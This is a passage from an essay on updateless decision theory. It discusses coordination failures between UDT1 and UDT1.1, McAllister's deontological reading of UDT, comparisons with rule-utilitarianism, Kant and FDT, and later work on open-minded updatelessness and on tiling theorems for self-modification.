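This failure requires the two runs to receive different inputs. If both received the same input, a UDT1 agent would choose one output for both, comparing $20 for A with $2 for B. A later discussion, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, includes a game of this kind. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. They win $100 if both press the first, $200 if both press the second, and nothing if they press different ones. The post's writer thought UDT1 could solve this game because it looks for provable facts about what happens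 if everyone with a given observation acts in the same way. Another participant suspected that solving it reliably would require UDT1.1, since UDT1 depends on assumptions about how the two choices are correlated.

The writer also considered a version of Dai's game in which both copies prefer A on input 1 and B on input 2 to the reverse. This version has a single best policy, so there is no tie to break. But UDT1 still has no obvious proof that the first copy's choice of A leads to any particular payoff, because the second copy has a different input. On this account, UDT1.1's advantage is that it considers the responses to different inputs together.

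Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, described a related difficulty years before UDT. Two copies of a person, who do not know which copy they are, each choose option 1 or option 2. If both choose 1, the person wins a good television and a stereo. If both choose 2, the person wins the good television and a worse one, a less attractive pair. Depending on the utilities, a copy that expects the other to choose 2 may do best by also choosing 2. Dai answered that the copies could coordinate on option 1, either beforehand or implicitly.

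The gap between single choices and policies also appears in a more general setting. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* considers agents that respond only to their current observation. It gives a condition on policies, roughly that each choice is best according to causal decision theory, given suitable probabilities for where the agent is. Every best policy meets this condition, but so do some worse ones.

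For example, suppose a driver passes two junctions that look identical. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If the driver's policy is always to leave, driving on just once lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, because the driver then leaves at the second junction. But a policy of always driving on is worth twice as much as a policy of always leaving. UDT1 would handle this case correctly because both junctions give it the same input, but it might not when the inputs differ.

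### How the exchange ended

Dai was not sure that the three conditions answered Nesov's charge, and he asked whether they could be extended to players with different preferences. In his example, two otherwise identical agents each choose C or D. If they choose the same option, both get 0. If they choose differently, one gets 4 and the other gets 5, depending on who chose which. The agents disagree about which of these two outcomes is better, and Dai could see no principled way to decide between them. He thought the discussion might be moot if McAllister's approach could not deal with such games.

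Nesov objected to the first condition. Two functions satisfy all three conditions, and nothing in the game favours one over the other, so he did not see how the agent could be certain which history would occur. McAllister answered that a builder could choose between the two with a simple rule such as alphabetical order. Nesov replied that builders choose a general algorithm for the mathematical intuition, not its results for a particular game. The algorithm has to work out its own probabilities from the world program and may revise them if it has more time to compute. He added that if it cannot work out what will happen, it should be uncertain, though it might still find something that favours one option enough to settle the choice.

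A very small tilt in the probabilities could be enough. Suppose run 1 in Dai's game thinks that run 2 will output B with probability b, whatever run 1 does. Run 1 then expects 20b from A and 20(1 − b) from B, so it outputs A whenever b is above 0.5. For them to win, run 2 must think that run 1 will probably output A. If each run thinks the other will probably output B, both output A and win nothing. Nesov's suggestion therefore still needs an explanation of why the two runs would have opposite expectations.

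In his reply to Dai, McAllister agreed that an agent can easily coordinate its future copies before it receives its input, and that this gives a simple algorithm. But he acknowledged that it was "far from clear" to him how a copy that has seen one input could control a copy that has seen another. He still expected a local solution to exist, because players who have never been copies of each other also need to coordinate and cannot rely on a decision made in advance.

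By the end, McAllister and Nesov largely agreed that a full solution would have to explain why a builder should choose one of the UDT1 agents that win, and do so using principles not made for a particular game. Nesov regarded this as a scientific problem about what mathematical intuition is, and expected the answer to change UDT1 itself. He thought he saw a way to explain the choice of whole policies in terms of local decisions, and promised more detail if it worked out.

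### Which acts are right

For McAllister's deontological agent, the right act maximizes the act-evaluating function. Whether that function scores acts or policies makes no difference in the mugging, where UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree, but it matters in the test game with payoffs of $20 and $2. Under UDT1 with the losing mathematical intuition, B scores 2 and A scores 0, so run 1 acts rightly by outputting B. The best policy under UDT1.1 prescribes A, so outputting B is wrong by that standard.

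An agent that follows the policy standard is in one way closer to a traditional deontologist. Suppose a fault makes run 2 output B. If run 1 follows the best policy and outputs A, the agent gets nothing, whereas it would have earned $2 if run 1 had output B. Run 1 has still done what the policy requires, which would satisfy a deontological agent.

But UDT1.1 scores policies, not single acts. Calling an act right whenever it belongs to a best policy is too permissive, as Dai's original game shows. Outputting A on input 1 and B on input 2 is a best policy, and so is the reverse. Each run could therefore output A and be acting rightly, even though together they would win nothing. To avoid this, the standard must specify one of the tied policies, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule helps determine which acts are right.

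## Later work on the same questions, 2010 to 2026

Other writers have since taken up two questions in McAllister's essay, without building on it. One is whether "deontologist" is a good description of an agent whose only principle is a calculation of expected utility. The other is why an agent that has seen how the coin landed should defer to weights fixed before the toss.

### Rule-utilitarians and Kant

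A commenter under the essay thought McAllister had the comparison backwards. The commenter described a deontologist as someone who follows a function that doesn't depend on the state of the world, which might as well be called UDT. But a UDT agent's function may have nothing to do with rights, virtues or moral laws, so the commenter preferred "All deontologists are UDT" to the reverse. McAllister answered that he was reasonably comfortable with human deontologists and wanted to use that familiarity to understand UDT agents. He said that describing deontologists as UDT agents would only make them harder to understand.

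The commenter's slogan is wrong about behavior. Suppose someone's only principles are to keep promises and to harm nobody. Those principles are as fixed as any UDT agent's, but this person never promised Omega anything and has no duty to pay. A UDT agent pays because, on principle, it also counts worlds that its observations have ruled out.

The same commenter thought the idea might also be called rule-utilitarianism. Rule-utilitarians judge rules by their results and judge acts by whether they follow those rules. UDT1.1 has this structure, since the agent picks the best policy and then follows it. But rule-utilitarians usually ask which rules would do the most good if people in general followed them, while a UDT agent evaluates a policy for itself and for whatever depends logically on its choice. A rule-utilitarian who keeps a burdensome promise can also point to the good that promise-keeping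 does elsewhere in the actual world, but a UDT agent that has just paid Omega cannot point to any such good.

In August 2010, another LessWrong contributor half-jokingly compared UDT with Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids acting in a way that would defeat your own purpose if everyone did the same. For example, you may not take out a loan you don't intend to repay, because if everyone did that, nobody would lend. In the contributor's summary, you choose as though for all rational agents under Kant's rule, and as though for every agent running your algorithm under UDT. The contributor conceded that the similarity was superficial, because Kant held that lying is wrong even if the fate of the world depends on it.

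In the loan example, UDT and Kant's test can give different answers. Suppose the lender cannot predict the borrower, and hardly any other borrowers run the same algorithm. Lending will then continue after a default, so a UDT agent that values only money will keep the loan. Kant's test still forbids this, because the borrower must consider what would happen if everyone defaulted, whether or not their choices are connected. UDT's answer also depends on the stakes. If Omega's prize were $50 instead of $10,000, paying would be worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −$25, and the right act would be to refuse. UDT doesn't require the agent's utility function to include duties or rights, so "deontologist" can describe at most why the agent acts, not what it will do.

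### Same acts, different reasons

Moral philosophers have studied whether two theories that require the same acts can still disagree. In *Going Algorithmic*, Marius Baumann examines methods for turning one kind of theory into another. To "consequentialize" a theory, one counts whatever it treats as morally relevant as part of the outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence.

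Agent-relative duties are hard to capture in a single ranking of outcomes. Many deontologists think that Paula must keep her one promise even if breaking it would let Robert keep two of his. If the ranking valued Paula's promise above Robert's two, Robert would have to break his whenever that would let her keep hers. Consequentializers therefore rank outcomes separately for each person.

"Deontologizing" goes the other way, turning a consequentialist theory into a deontological one. One takes each act that the theory favors for its outcome, holds that the act is required whatever its outcome, and gives a different explanation of why it is right. McAllister did much the same to UDT. One version that Baumann discusses ranks acts in the same order as their outcomes, as the act-evaluating function does. Another version is a long list of dos and don'ts, one for each case, and the lookup table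 of a UDT1.1 agent is such a list. Baumann objects that a bare list does not explain why the acts on it are right. McAllister's explanation is that right acts maximize the function, but his agent has no further reason to care about the function.

The philosopher James Dreier argues that a theory and its consequentialized twin differ only in wording, like 100° Celsius and 212° Fahrenheit. He thinks calling an outcome good adds nothing substantial to the claim that we should choose it. Baumann favors the view that the two are rival theories, because a moral theory also has to explain what makes acts right.

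Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, describes a case in which the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. A deontologist can forbid the killing simply because of the kind of act it is. Someone who always wants the best outcome can also forbid it, by holding that one killing committed to prevent two others is a worse outcome than the two. Dougherty counts the deontologist's theory as deontological because it forbids a type of act even when the act would have good consequences. He suggests that it is not consequentialist, because one can state and defend it without mentioning good outcomes.

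If Dreier's argument applies to UDT, McAllister's three accounts of the agent may be the same account in different words. Baumann's position is more favorable to McAllister, because benefiting a merely possible world and doing what is right are different reasons to pay. However, moral theories compete to explain what makes an act right, while McAllister's accounts describe the agent's motives. A UDT program may have no motives, in which case there would be no fact about which account is correct.

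One can also consequentialize McAllister's deontologist by replacing it with an ordinary agent that updates on what it sees and considers only what its acts cause. This agent's utility is 1 if it performs the act that the function ranks highest, and 0 otherwise. After the coin lands tails, paying gets it 1 and refusing gets it 0, so it pays to bring about a result in the actual world. Whether this agent is a deontologist or a consequentialist with peculiar values depends on whether having acted rightly counts as an outcome.

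### Why defer to an earlier plan?

In a later LessWrong exchange about the mugging, one participant defended paying by asking how an agent should choose a decision procedure. An agent that compares procedures before any toss, using its current expectations, will prefer one that pays. If a procedure favors committing in advance but then favors a different action when the time comes, it is inconsistent, which counts against it. One could instead judge each procedure by the expected value it would assign once the situation arises, but any procedure would pass that test because it would be judged by its own standard.

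The other participant accepted all this for future muggings. In Nesov's problem, however, the coin has already landed and the agent never considered the matter beforehand, so the participant asked why a commitment the agent would have made, but didn't, should matter. The participant also asked whether you would let Omega cut off your hand because Omega would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way.

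The defender replied that an agent learns how to decide over many problems, and may refuse a few muggings before it settles on paying. But the defender thereby concedes that refusing can be reasonable for an agent that has not yet adopted the principle, which was the case the objector had raised. McAllister's agent avoids this difficulty only because its builders adopted the principle for it.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticized the appeal to successful agents. His target was functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had developed. FDT evaluates an act by supposing that FDT itself recommends it. If you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face a similar situation again, FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend not to target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls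 this advice insane, since you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

Defenders of FDT answer that its followers do better. Schwarz thinks this depends on what one measures. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay do better, but people known to refuse are blackmailed less often. He accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should take that lower risk into account. But the best design also depends on the environment, which might punish followers of FDT, and on what the agent cares about. An engineer could instead build an agent that follows causal decision theory but has enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in.

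In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, so FDT recommends that he have children and be miserable.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows how success in Newcomb's problem can depend on the environment, in particular on how much changing the agent's decision theory would change the prediction. Suppose the closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty, while the second box always holds $1,000. If adopting a theory that takes only the closed box raises the chance of that prediction by d, the agent gains an average of $1,000,000 × d and gives up $1,000, so adopting the theory pays only if d exceeds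 0.001. The value of d is 1 if the prediction depends entirely on the agent's theory, and 0 if the theory has no effect on it, in which case taking both boxes earns more.

Schwarz's criticism weakens McAllister's picture only slightly, because that picture already gives the builder and the agent different reasons. It is a more serious objection to the hope that people could learn from UDT what they ought to do, because a person has no builder who collects the winnings. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the dispute over FDT as an impasse and proposes treating such theories as theories of commitment instead of decision.

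In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski rejects a similar compromise, on which UDT evaluates policies, its rivals evaluate acts, and both can be right. He thinks like a designer who puts a decision procedure into a problem and sees how it performs. The procedure may be consulted several times in one problem, as when Omega works out what you would do after tails. Demski argues that if the agent's expectations match what the problem actually produces, the procedure with the highest average return pays Omega. He also thinks that an agent's decisions should share a purpose, so good advice should not set them against one another. But he acknowledges that causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's current beliefs, while UDT also needs prior weights, which the decision problem does not supply.

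### An earlier self that knows too little

A commenter under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) says that, from an updateless standpoint, learning is reacting to new information as your past self would have wanted. This is appealing when the past self had sensible beliefs. Demski tests the idea on a harder case in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024). Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. The prior weights never change, so a UDT agent that accepts the first request accepts them all, and after two years it has paid $10,400. Demski expects that many people who would pay at first would eventually feel foolish.

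Demski's more general worry concerns learning. An agent needs broad prior weights to discover what sort of world it is in, but broad weights include strange worlds. He imagines a world of lizards who reward agents for refusing Omega on Earth. If this world has a prior weight of 0.5, the rewards can outweigh Omega's prize, and the agent will then refuse no matter how much evidence it has that it lives on Earth. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an ordinary Bayesian can also start with a bad prior, for example by expecting a god to reward people after death for not eating apples. But the Bayesian can abandon a belief when evidence against it arrives, whereas a UDT agent keeps its prior weights.

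Demski responds by letting the weights change slowly. His "eventual learning" condition requires an agent to update its weights on some of what it has seen, and eventually on every observation. Such an agent would eventually stop paying Omega on the old coin, but Demski wants it to still pay on new ones. LessWrong's page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, describes the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

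Cole Wyeth takes the objection further in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. He asks how far back the commitments should go, since any that date from before the agent existed would be made with no knowledge of the universe beyond what pure reason can supply. Dai's version also does not update on mathematics, so an agent that was once wrong about a calculation may follow a bad strategy forever. Wyeth proposes instead an agent that uses evidential decision theory to choose a policy for the future, based on everything it now knows. He concedes that a newly created agent could still commit too early.

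McAllister's builder avoids some of this trouble by using the probabilities it has when it writes the program, which already exclude many strange worlds. But the builder must be able to write those probabilities down. In Demski's essay, an imagined critic first wants to give an AI exactly our own prior, then admits that we don't fully know what it is, and concludes that the AI should learn which prior is correct. A builder in this position would have reason to let the agent revise its weights rather than fix the act-evaluating function permanently.

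### When a UDT agent would leave itself alone

Supporters of UDT often say that, unlike its rivals, it gives an agent no reason to rewrite itself. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing this. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport provided some in *Understanding Trust* (2025), which they describe as mathematical sketches. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it over time.

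In their model, a policy π maps observations to actions, p is the agent's prior and u is its utility. Some actions are self-modifying: they force the agent to take particular actions on other observations. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent, as when a robot only pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. The effective policy eff(π) replaces every self-modification in π with its counterpart and includes the forced actions directly, so it produces the same outward behavior as π.

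The theorem for UDT1.1 assumes that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. If a policy π contains a self-modification, its effective policy, eff(π), contains none and has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses every action in advance in one calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust.

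UDT1 chooses one action at a time, so trust matters more. A second theorem also assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions looks at least as good on its own. This assumption fails in the test game with payoffs of $20 and $2. Outputting A on both inputs is the better policy, but with the losing mathematical intuition, A has an expected payoff of zero in each run. The theorem doesn't solve the coordination problem, because its assumption rules the problem out.

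In the third theorem, the UDT1 agent reasons about its own decision procedure. It knows that it will choose whatever maximizes expected utility, but not which action that will be. Each self-modification can change its response to only one observation. Given further assumptions about fairness and coordination, the agent again has no strict preference for modifying itself. The weak point is the assumption that the agent's estimate of the value of its future choice is at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to remove this assumption, in one version by requiring the agent to explore its environment.

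These results fit McAllister's deontologist, which would have no reason, by its own standard, to replace that standard. They don't favor his account over the other two, because the proofs use only p and u and don't depend on which world is actual. They also don't show that the standard is good. The theorems evaluate every modification by the agent's original prior, so an agent that gives the lizards' world a large weight could meet the same conditions and leave itself unmodified.

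Demski and colleagues examine bad priors using a variation on the mugging. The coin has an unknown bias, and Omega shows you several practice tosses before the one that counts. Omega asks you for $10 if the coin lands on one side and would have paid you a $100 prize if it had landed on the other. Let h be the probability, given the practice tosses, of the side on which Omega asks. If Omega bases the prize on what you would do after seeing those same tosses, paying has an expected value of 100(1 − h) − 10h, so a UDT1.1 agent pays only if h is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything you might have seen, the agent pays regardless of what the tosses showed.

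A fixed standard can therefore require an agent to respond to evidence, as McAllister's view allows. This is harder to extend to mathematical ignorance, because an agent that is still working out what follows from its beliefs starts with nearly arbitrary ones. Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about how to keep these early beliefs from doing lasting damage.

### Dai's doubts

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai himself wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. It had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems together, but he had not expected the remaining problems to stay open so long. One is how humans should reason about the logical connections between their choices and other people's, since UDT assumes that an agent can inspect its own source code and humans cannot. When a reader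 took him to mean that UDT might have been a wrong turn entirely, Dai said that this was a bit stronger than he would put it, "but basically yes".

In one of his puzzles, McAllister's claim that a builder can do no better than UDT does not hold. Suppose a population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few causal agents that nobody can identify, and random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. The UDT agents cooperate because their opponents probably reason as they do. The causal agents defect and do better. A builder adding one more agent could therefore do better by making it a causal one, provided that other builders' choices don't depend on this builder's.

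In his reply to Wyeth, Dai again declined to defend UDT overall, but he saw a strong motivation for something like it. He argued that we cannot rule out that every mathematical structure exists, or that we should care about all of them, and that a decision theory has to allow for this. Wyeth put the probability of this kind of hypothesis at about 33%, but suspected that a superintelligence would see that taking it seriously was a mistake. Dai's argument is close to the equal-footing view that McAllister attributed to him in 2010. Under that view, an agent that pays Omega needs no deontological explanation.
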